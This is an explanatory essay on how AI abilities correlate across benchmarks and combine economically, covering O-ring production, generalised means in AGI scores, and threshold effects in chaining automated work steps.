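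In his other test, he hid one of the four economic benchmarks at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the remaining eleven benchmarks. The plain average of those eleven already explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), in units where the scores have a variance of 1. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

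These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same result. But two methods based on decision trees, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions, did worse with three factors on all four benchmarks. The error rose by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they predicted best, and tree methods often predict poorly from so few examples. That is reasonable, but he had not specified in his plan which method would decide the question, and the tree methods' losses were several times larger than the linear methods' gain.

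Using three factors also improved linear predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Zhu did not test hiding all four economic benchmarks at once. That would have been harder, because each hidden score could no longer be predicted partly from the other three. This evidence suggests that a single index captures most of the differences between models on work-like tests, and that using more factors adds a little.

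### What is left after the general factor

After removing general capability from its own data, Epoch AI found one further component, of borderline statistical significance. Models with high values on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

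A later comparison supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used versions of the index that each cover one field. Most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than their general score would predict, and lower in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

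Krakauer makes the bolder claim that AI abilities are becoming more specialised underneath the general factor. After removing the first component from his five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and that the ten averaged −0.24. Removing that component would produce a similar average even if there were no trade-off between abilities. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in it, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. If those remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

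After accounting for the general factor, scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on school word problems and short programming exercises (0.53). Scores on school word problems and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). This suggests a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, but the evidence comes from 19 models and the tenth of the variance that the general factor didn't explain.

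He also reports that the general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. This is very weak evidence of specialisation, because the later group contains only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain at least half of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated.

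The reason one factor explains so much matters more for the returns to AI than the exact share it explains. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world developers have to pay for progress in each field separately, so broad progress continues only while they can fund it.

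Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. It thinks developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance in other fields. An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be a cleaner test, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

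### Models that grow together

Benchmark scores can correlate because models improve over time, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two in the same order.

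The correlation between a model's abilities in different fields can depend heavily on which models are compared. Suppose that a model's score in each field is its general ability plus an independent strength or weakness that has a standard deviation of 3 points. Across several years of models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the correlation between two fields is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. Among the best models of a single month, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the correlation drops to 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31. The models are equally uneven across fields in both cases, but the growth in general ability over several years makes the unevenness harder to see.

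Krakauer and Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark's scores and repeating the analysis. In the table, Krakauer's shares are of all variance and Zhu's are of the variance the benchmarks have in common, so the rows can be compared only by how much the share changes within each.

| Data | Models or configurations | General factor's share | After removing the trend over time |
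|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | 22 | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, all configurations | 96 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one entry per model | 89 | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The general factor shrinks but remains dominant in every row. The size of the drop is uncertain. For the 96 configurations, Zhu's 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned more.

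Subtracting the release date doesn't remove another source of correlation between tests, the difference between large and small models. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which has an ECI score of 156.5, and two cheaper versions, Mini and Nano, which have scores of 149.3 and 146.3. A cheaper version tends to do worse at nearly everything, so families like this produce a general factor even among models released in the same month. Zhu cites a thesis by Ryan Kearns in which adjusting for model size on an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

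We therefore know less about the unevenness of today's best models, often called jaggedness, than we might infer from the high correlations. Direct comparisons show some unevenness. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse on GDPval than Zhu's method predicted from its other scores, while a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning did better than predicted by more than a standard deviation. The field-specific indices let us roughly convert this unevenness into time. At a rate of 14 points a year, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 is about four months further ahead in mathematics than in general ability.

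All these methods compare models only with one another. If every model is bad at something most people find easy, such as judging whether a stack of boxes will fall, the task counts as difficult in the index and no model looks uneven. An employer who wants to replace a person would notice the weakness, so AI systems can be much more uneven compared with people than with one another.

### Rising together is not the same as working together

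Two abilities are complements when improving one makes an improvement in the other worth more to the user. In symbols, ∂²*V*/∂*a*∂*b* > 0, where *V*(*a*, *b*) is the value of a system with abilities *a* and *b*. Benchmark scores don't measure this value, so they can't show whether two abilities are complements. Even a perfect correlation between the scores would show only that models with more of one ability also have more of the other.

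Two abilities can improve together across models without making each other more valuable. Models that translate well into French usually translate well into Spanish, but a company that sells only in France gains nothing from the Spanish. Some abilities that improve together are even substitutes. A model that has memorized more law has less need to search for it, although newer models are better at both recall and search. Abilities can also be complements without being correlated. Designing a chemistry experiment and controlling a robot arm might be worth far more together than apart, even if the models that are best at one are mediocre at the other.

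A strong general factor also makes complementarity harder to detect. Suppose two abilities always have the same level *g*, and value grows as *g*². The abilities could multiply each other's value, *V* = *ab*, or one could have increasing returns by itself, *V* = *a*², while the other adds nothing. Data from past models would fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers need models that are strong in one ability and weak in the other, which are rarer when the general factor is stronger.

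## How can many abilities together be worth more than their sum?

Economists have two standard formulas for inputs that depend on one another. One is an average that penalises weak inputs. With this formula, a weak ability holds back the strong ones, but improving every ability by the same proportion improves the whole only by that proportion, so a bottleneck is not in itself a sign of increasing returns. The other is a product in which every factor has to be high. Here, improving every ability a little can improve the result a great deal, until the result nears a ceiling.

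### Averages that penalise weak spots

Suppose an AI system has *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The generalised mean of the scores is

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, *M* is the ordinary average, and an extra point adds the same amount to *M* whichever score it raises. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit as *p* goes to −∞, only the lowest score counts. At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as *p* approaches 0, *M* approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores.

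Economists usually express the same idea through the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For this formula the elasticity is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when *p* = −1. If memory became 1% more expensive relative to mathematics, a developer who wanted to reach a given mean as cheaply as possible would cut the ratio of memory to mathematics by only 0.5%.

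Take a system that scores 8 in mathematics, 8 in writing and 2 in memory.

| Mean | *p* | Elasticity of substitution | Value for 8, 8, 2 | Two more points in mathematics | Two more points in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | infinite | 6.00 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 5.04 | +0.39 | +1.31 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.5 | 4.00 | +0.14 | +2.00 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |

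Under the harmonic mean, the memory upgrade raises the mean about 14 times as much as the mathematics upgrade. Even infinite skill in mathematics would lift the mean only from 4 to 4.8. Somebody who follows the mathematics scores would conclude that AI progress has stopped mattering, while somebody who follows memory would see large returns, though the same formula produces both results. The returns to memory also shrink as it catches up. Raising memory from 2 to 4 adds 2 points to the mean, from 4 to 6 adds 1.2, and from 6 to 8 adds 0.8.

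Under the harmonic mean, the two abilities are also complements, meaning that upgrading both adds more than the sum of upgrading each alone. The mathematics upgrade alone adds 0.14 and the memory upgrade alone adds 2.00, but together they add 2.32, because the mathematics upgrade adds 0.32 once memory has reached 4.

### Bottlenecks without increasing returns

Doubling all three scores, to 16, 16 and 4, exactly doubles every mean in the table. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Fixing a severe bottleneck can improve a system dramatically even if improving all its abilities together doesn't bring increasing returns.

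Returns increase only if value grows faster than the mean. Suppose value is *V* = *M*^*r*. Doubling every ability then multiplies value by 2^*r*, so improving everything together brings increasing returns if *r* is above 1 and diminishing returns if it is below 1. The abilities are complements whenever *r* is greater than *p*, which is a different condition. With *p* = −1 and *r* = 0.5, a weak memory holds back the other abilities, yet doubling every ability raises value by only 41%. With *p* = 1 and *r* = 2, doubling every ability quadruples value, even though any ability can fully replace any other in the mean.

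Estimating *r* for AI is difficult because stretching the scale on which we measure ability changes *r*. We can avoid this problem by measuring reliability, the chance that a system does something correctly, because it has a true zero and a true maximum. The economist's second formula uses reliability directly.

### The O-ring product

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a formula for work in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Expected output is

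*y* = *k*^*α* · (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ) · *nB*,

where *k* is capital, *α* is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, *n* is the number of tasks, and *B* is the output per worker when every task goes perfectly and there is one unit of capital. Each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives a worker's attempt at one task, on average. If a mistake ruins everything, *q* is just the probability of success, and the product of the *q*s is the chance that the whole job succeeds.

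A job that needs ten abilities, each 80% reliable, succeeds 11% of the time. Raising one ability to 90% increases the job's success rate to 12%, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points, and making that ability perfect increases it only to 13%. Raising all ten to 90% increases the success rate to 35%, a gain of 24 points, whereas ten separate gains of 1.3 points would total 13. The arithmetic is the same as for a long task that repeats one ability many times, except that here a developer can improve one ability and leave the other nine alone.

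In the earlier formula, *p* is 0 and *r* is 10, because the product of ten reliabilities is their geometric mean raised to the tenth power. The increasing returns come from the number of tasks. With ten tasks, doubling every reliability from 40% to 80% multiplies the chance of success by 1,024.

The chance of success rises more and more steeply with reliability until reliability reaches its limit of 100%. Developers more often describe progress as cutting the error rate, and on that scale the curve is S-shaped. Halving the errors adds 10 points to the chance of success when reliability goes from 60% to 80%, 24 points from 80% to 90%, 25 from 90% to 95%, and 18 from 95% to 97.5%. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the remaining errors but adds only about 9 points, because the job already succeeds 90% of the time. The same ten abilities can bring increasing returns early on and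 diminishing returns later, with no change in how they depend on one another.

Weakness in one task also reduces the value of skill in others. Kremer imagines halving the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting throughout an economy. Output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of extra skill in every other task, which gives workers in those tasks less reason to improve. If AI abilities combine like this, a developer may gain little from improving an AI's reasoning until somebody fixes an unrelated weakness.

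It is less clear whether AI abilities are together worth more than their sum, because Kremer's formula depends on two assumptions that may not suit software. He assumes that mistakes are independent. If the same difficult cases defeat all ten abilities, a system whose abilities are each 80% reliable would complete 80% of jobs, not 11%. He also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not make one good one. But an AI system can easily try again. If a reliable checker catches every failure, two independent attempts at a task with 80% reliability succeed 96% of the time. A job with ten such tasks then succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%, even though none of the ten abilities has improved.

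Kremer mentions a similar exception, a cockpit where one pilot backs up the other. The flight succeeds unless both fail, so each pilot's skill lowers the value of the other's. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* divides the economy into O-ring jobs and "foolproof" jobs. In foolproof jobs, two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent worker, and returns diminish. A single exponent is therefore unlikely to fit all uses of AI.

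Kremer distinguishes complementarity from increasing returns. His central result, that firms group workers of similar skill, requires only that each worker's skill raise the value of the others'. It holds even when doubling everyone's skill less than doubles output. Whether output more or less than doubles is, in his view, an empirical question, and the answer presumably differs between industries. As evidence for the O-ring formula, he lists patterns that fit it, such as the enormous wage gaps between countries, but he concedes that each may have other causes.

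### When better abilities open up new uses

The ceiling in the O-ring example exists because the job always has ten tasks. Kremer also considers firms that choose how complicated a product to make, as when a firm switches from bicycles to cars. More tasks mean more ways to fail, but also a more valuable product if nothing goes wrong. Splitting an existing task in two doesn't count as adding a task, since handing the bolt to one worker and the nut to another creates no new risk.

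He assumes that the value of output per task, *B*(*n*), rises with the number of tasks, but at a decreasing rate. A firm then does best where −ln *q* = *B*′(*n*)/*B*(*n*), so more reliable workers take on more complicated products. The table shows the effect on returns when *B*(*n*) is the square root of *n* and capital is left out. Its output columns have no natural unit, so only their proportions matter.

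| Reliability per task | Best number of tasks | Output per worker at that number | Output per worker with ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 50 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

When the number of tasks is fixed at ten, the first tenfold cut in errors adds 1.8 to output per worker and the next adds 0.3. When firms can choose the number of tasks, the same two cuts add 3.0 and 9.3. Returns to reliability grow in this second case even though the value of extra complexity diminishes. But they would flatten as before if nothing with more than ten tasks were worth making. How long increasing returns last therefore depends partly on how many valuable complicated jobs the economy has, and not only on AI.

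Reliability is the depth of an ability. Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011) offer a formula for breadth in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*. They model a country as a set of capabilities that it cannot import, and assume that it makes every product for which it has all the required capabilities. Each capability is either present or absent.

Suppose the world has 20 capabilities and each product has a 20% chance of needing each one, independently. A country can make a product only if the product needs none of the capabilities the country lacks, so a country with *k* capabilities can make 0.8^(20−*k*) of all products. A country with five can make 3.5% of them, and a sixth capability adds about 0.9 percentage points. A country with 18 can make 64%, and one more adds 16 points. Each new capability multiplies the number of products by 1.25, so the gains keep growing until the country has all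 20. A poor country has little incentive to acquire a capability it can hardly use, which Hausmann and Hidalgo call a quiescence trap.

Trade data fit the general idea. In 2000, Cameroon, Chile and the Netherlands each had about 15 million people, but Cameroon exported goods in 91 of 772 categories, Chile in 487 and the Netherlands in 745. On average, 87 other countries also exported each of Cameroon's goods, compared with 41 for each of the Dutch goods. Diversified countries seem to make both common and rare products. This counts against the O-ring theory, which predicts that highly skilled countries leave simple products to others.

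Hausmann and Hidalgo don't observe capabilities directly but infer them from the exports that the capabilities are meant to explain, and their basic version underestimates how much countries differ in the number of products they export. Counting products also treats a shirt and a jet engine as equal. The formula is useful for AI mainly because it shows how breadth could bring increasing returns even if no individual ability did. Gaining a lasting memory might make an AI system usable for many jobs if the system already has the other abilities those jobs need, but it would add little to a system that could barely write. Such results depend on the functions one assumes. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) gives conditions under which having more of one capability, with the others fixed, lowers its marginal contribution to the growth of output.

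### Scoring an AI system on ten abilities

The choice of average has already changed how researchers judge AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It assigns up to 10 points to each of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human mental tests.

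| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total is an arithmetic mean, so GPT-5's high score in mathematics offsets its complete inability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues are uneasy about this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability, and call their equal weights one option among many.

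*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the arithmetic mean with the generalised mean, averaged over every exponent from −1 to 1. It starts from a score of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
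| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati concludes that the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress. It does give higher scores than Fourati's stricter average, but it shows a smaller proportional improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 by the arithmetic mean and more than three times as high by Fourati's average. The ratio is larger by Fourati's average because GPT-5 raised several abilities from zero.

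### How much the zeros decide

A single zero makes both the geometric and harmonic means zero, however high the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of a thousandth would raise that to about 31%, and a floor of a hundredth to about 39%. The hundredth would also raise Fourati's overall score for GPT-5 from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory can distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so much of the difference between these scores comes from a choice of floor that the data can't settle.

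The score also depends on the range of exponents. For a model that scores zero on any ability, nearly all exponents below *p* = 0 add nothing, so including that half of Fourati's range roughly halves the score. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 46%.

Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that has 30% of human ability at storing memories and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. This looks like the strongest case of high returns to repairing a weakness, but it also comes largely from the floor. More than half of the jump would occur as memory rose from a millionth of human ability to 1%, an improvement hardly any user would notice.

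Another problem with zeros is that dividing an ability into smaller parts usually reveals more of them. GPT-5 scores 60% in hearing because it is good at recognising speech and fairly good at producing it, but it gets no marks for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Taking a weighted geometric mean of those parts lowers its hearing score to 1.4%, and the same method lowers its reasoning score from 70% to 19%. Fourati takes these falls as a sign that even 24% is too generous. They seem at least as good a reason to doubt the strict rule, since a system that transcribes speech perfectly but has no sense of rhythm is still very useful to someone who wants a transcript.

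To support the 24% score for GPT-5, he notes that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. But test-makers decide how hard to make their questions, so percentages from two unrelated tests can agree by chance. GPT-5 would have scored far higher on easier puzzles, even with the same balance of abilities.

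### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zero for memory therefore describes a 2025 model and is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

Fourati applied his formula to slightly newer models, but with 17 benchmarks in place of the ten human abilities. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, which isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24% because the tests are different. The published benchmark scores show how much the exponent affects a comparison between two strong models. Gemini 3 Pro gets 72% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gets 58% by the arithmetic mean, but they get 61% and 11% by the harmonic mean.

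Nearly all of GPT-5.1's fall comes from two benchmarks. It scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, which may well be a weakness that users notice. It also scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a collection of very hard contest problems, but 94% on another mathematics competition. A harmonic mean treats the hardest test as the weakest ability, so it can penalise a model severely for failing problems that almost nobody can solve. Fourati warns that any such score needs to be read in light of the tests behind it, which is especially important here.

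### Do the ten abilities and the exponent suit AI?

The ten domains describe how people differ, and AI systems may not differ in the same ways. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 language models on 37 benchmarks and found that some abilities people expect to go together in humans were uncorrelated in the models. Human categories described some of the abilities of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the study included too few larger models to give a stable result for them.

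The number of domains is a choice too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) condenses the same ten into two: reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge. A mean over two broad categories can hide a zero in one of the ten domains that would dominate a strict mean over all ten. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines competing definitions of AGI, concludes that the psychological theory fixes the domains but leaves researchers to choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to add up the results.

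Choosing an exponent based on evidence would require data on how useful AI systems with uneven abilities are in practice, and little exists. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on automated advice for researchers, reproduces an AI-written summary of a study that tested language models on tasks requiring two abilities and found that the weaker one limited the result. This evidence is second-hand, and according to the summary, the study covered only pairs of abilities.

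Hendrycks and colleagues supply some evidence in the other direction, although they present it as a criticism of current AI. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, such as an entire codebase, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Both methods substitute a strong ability for a weak one, so taking the minimum of the abilities is too strict a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long texts are expensive and that the method fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the elasticity of substitution between memory and reading may be fairly high for tasks that take an afternoon but close to zero for tasks that take a month.

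The value of combining abilities also depends on what the system is for. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, and that some strategically relevant kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. One of their examples is an AI that can plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. Such an AI would not need musical ability, but it would need several other abilities at once, and a failure in any of them might ruin the attack.

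## Why might the payoff from automating work come in jumps?

In the basic O-ring formula, the list of tasks is fixed and output changes smoothly as the quality of each task improves. But a firm that uses AI can also change who does each step and where somebody checks the result. There are a limited number of ways to arrange a job, and a small improvement in AI can make a different arrangement the cheapest.

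### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI and check the result. Consecutive AI steps can also form a chain, in which the AI runs straight through and the person checks only the final result. If that result is wrong, the AI has to start the chain again.

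Suppose a job has three steps, and an AI gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. A check takes half an hour of human time, whether it covers one step or several, and the AI's own time isn't counted. Each step needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so checking every step takes an average of 1.5/*q* hours. All three steps are right with probability *q*³, so checking only at the end takes an average of 0.5/*q*³ hours. Checking only at the end takes less human time when *q*² is greater than 1/3, or *q* is above about 0.58.

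With ten steps, checking every step takes 5/*q* hours and checking only the last takes 0.5/*q*¹⁰ hours, so checking only the last is faster when *q* is above about 0.77. Longer chains need a more reliable AI, but they also save more time. At 99% reliability, checking all ten steps takes about five hours, while checking only the last takes 33 minutes.

The firm can also chain some steps and check others separately. In the three-step job, chaining two steps and checking the third separately is better than chaining all three or checking each one separately when *q* is between 0.50 and 0.62. In the ten-step job, two chains of five steps are cheaper than one chain of ten until *q* reaches about 0.87. Firms would therefore lengthen their chains in stages as AI improves.

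The next table adds the option of doing a step by hand in one hour.

| Reliability per step | Cheapest arrangement of three steps | Human time per job | Saved by one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All by hand | 3 h | nothing |
| 55% | Chain of two, third checked separately | 2 h 34 min | 4.6 min |
| 60% | Chain of two, third checked separately | 2 h 13 min | 3.6 min |
| 65% | Chain of three | 1 h 49 min | 5.0 min |
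| 80% | Chain of three | 59 min | 2.2 min |
| 95% | Chain of three | 35 min | 1.1 min |

Raising reliability from 30% to 50% saves no time. After that, each additional percentage point saves less than the one before, until the firm switches to a longer chain. The saving per point then jumps from 3.3 minutes to 6.2. Human time itself doesn't jump, because the old and new arrangements take equally long at that point.

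Demirer and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any sequence of steps in their model. Returns to AI quality diminish between thresholds, but at a threshold they never fall and usually jump. In one of their examples, an AI of quality *α* succeeds at an easy step with probability *α* and at a hard one with probability *α*¹¹. The firm uses no AI until *α* reaches 0.50, uses it only for the easy step until about 0.92, and then has it do both steps in a chain. At the second threshold, the saving from a small improvement in *α* becomes almost 30 times as large, so someone who measured returns just below 0.92 would badly underestimate the value of the next improvement.

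These results assume that a person can check a long chain as quickly as a single step and never misses an error. A manager who reviews a finished report may have to go back through the data behind it, which takes longer. Demirer and colleagues note that chains still save time if each extra step lengthens the check, as long as it adds less time than handling that step separately would take. Missed errors are a more serious problem for long chains, because nobody looks at the intermediate results where a mistake might be obvious.

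### Why the order of the steps matters

Chains can make it worth giving AI a step that a person does better. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three consecutive steps. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If the firm considers each step separately, it should leave the first two to the person and give the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving the AI all three as a chain takes 15.6. Although the AI usually fails at the middle step, letting it try spares the person both the slow first step and the equally slow check on it.

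Whether steps are worth automating can also depend on their order, which a count of the steps AI can do doesn't reflect. Suppose two steps take a person 8 units each and the AI succeeds at each 70% of the time, with checks that take 6 units. Two others take a person 6 units each, and the AI succeeds at each only 30% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the lowest total is 28 units, with no AI. If the two easy steps come first, the firm can have the AI do both before a single check, which lowers the total to about 24.

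Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two sets of data. O\*NET, a US government database, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations but not their order, so they had a language model put the tasks in order. The second database contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in an order that practitioners documented. They used Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with Claude to find out which steps people already give to AI.

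In both databases, AI steps occur next to each other more often than they would by chance. Runs of AI steps average 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. But with averages this low, most runs must be a single step, so long chains are rare.

In O\*NET, people were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or just after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations, or within the same kind of activity across occupations, which is still substantial given that people use AI for only 13% of O\*NET tasks. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference. If people in some occupations used AI for everything, the effect should have reached further than the next task.

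But neighbouring tasks are often similar, so someone who drafts letters with AI may well edit them with AI too, while still checking the result after each step. The data don't show whether anyone checked the work between the two steps, so we can't use them to tell this case from a chain.

The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. In the business processes, people used AI less where the steps it could help with were more scattered, even when the share of such steps was the same. The O\*NET data showed no clear effect. Demirer and colleagues suggest the results differ because only the business processes have a recorded order, which is plausible. However, they had to infer AI use in those processes from the most similar O\*NET tasks, and only 4% of the steps ended up marked as done by AI.

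They describe all these results as associations, not causal effects. None of the tests is a direct test of thresholds, which would require following the same firms as they rearrange their work while AI improves. National statistics might not reveal thresholds either. Firms differ in how well they can use the same AI, so they would reorganise at different times, and many separate jumps could add up to a smooth curve.

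### Automating tasks in bundles

Automation can also come in jumps when the tasks have no particular order. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas illustrates O-ring jobs with a cook who follows only most of a recipe and a drummer who is on the beat only most of the time.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's formula to such jobs and adds a limit on the worker's time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. The benefit of automating a task therefore depends on which other tasks the firm has automated. Firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve gradually.

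The payoff can jump even without the effect on the worker's time. Suppose a job earns $100 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. A worker gets each task right half the time, so the job earns $25 on average. A perfect machine for one task would raise this to $50, a gain of $25, so it isn't worth buying if it costs $30 per job. Two perfect machines would raise earnings to $100, a gain of $75 for a cost of $60. A firm that tried one machine at a time would reject both. As the machines improve, the firm should go directly from none to two once each is about 92% reliable.

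Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise when firms automate part of a job, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. Many forecasts of job losses add up how much of each occupation AI could do, as if the tasks were independent. If the tasks depend on one another, these forecasts will overstate the losses, at least until AI can do the remaining tasks too.

### When the last few per cent cost too much

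Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that the cheapest long-run arrangement is often for AI to do part of a task and a person to do the rest, because accuracy becomes steeply more expensive as it approaches perfection, while each further gain replaces less human work. This conclusion fits poorly with long chains.

Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to inspect photographs. A system that handles 90% of the work costs $5,000 a year, and each halving of the remaining work multiplies that cost by ten. Going to 95% would save another $5,000 in wages but cost another $45,000, so the firm stops at 90%. If a hundred firms shared the system, the extra cost would be $450 each, and 95% would be worth it. Going to 97.5% would still not be worth it, because it would cost each firm another $4,500 and save only $2,500.

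Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, software that interprets images. They combined training experiments with a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurately each task must be done. A firm that develops its own system could profitably automate work that makes up about 11% of the labour cost of the tasks computer vision could do, mostly by automating parts of tasks. Li and colleagues argue that language models have similar cost curves, but they did not estimate them.

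Li and colleagues differ from Demirer and colleagues mostly on who pays for accuracy. In the chain model, AI improves at no cost to the firm, whereas in Li and colleagues' model the firm pays for every gain. General-purpose models are closer to a shared system, because the developer spreads the cost over millions of users. Li and colleagues find that sharing greatly expands what is worth automating, and that firms then typically automate the large majority of a task. Their case for partial automation is therefore strongest where a firm needs its own system.

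Even a little human work can matter a lot if it falls in the middle of a job. In the ten-step example at 99% reliability, suppose a person has to do the fifth step by hand. This splits the AI's work into two chains, and the firm has to check each one. Checking time rises from 33 minutes to 63, not counting the time for the manual step.

### Teams of people and copies of an AI

So far, the firm has stayed the same while its work has changed. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, ask in *Organizing Intelligence* how AI might change which firms exist and how large they are. They warn repeatedly that their results are scenarios that follow from their model's assumptions, not forecasts.

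In their main example, coders score 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers the reverse. The researchers define a firm's competence as the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5.

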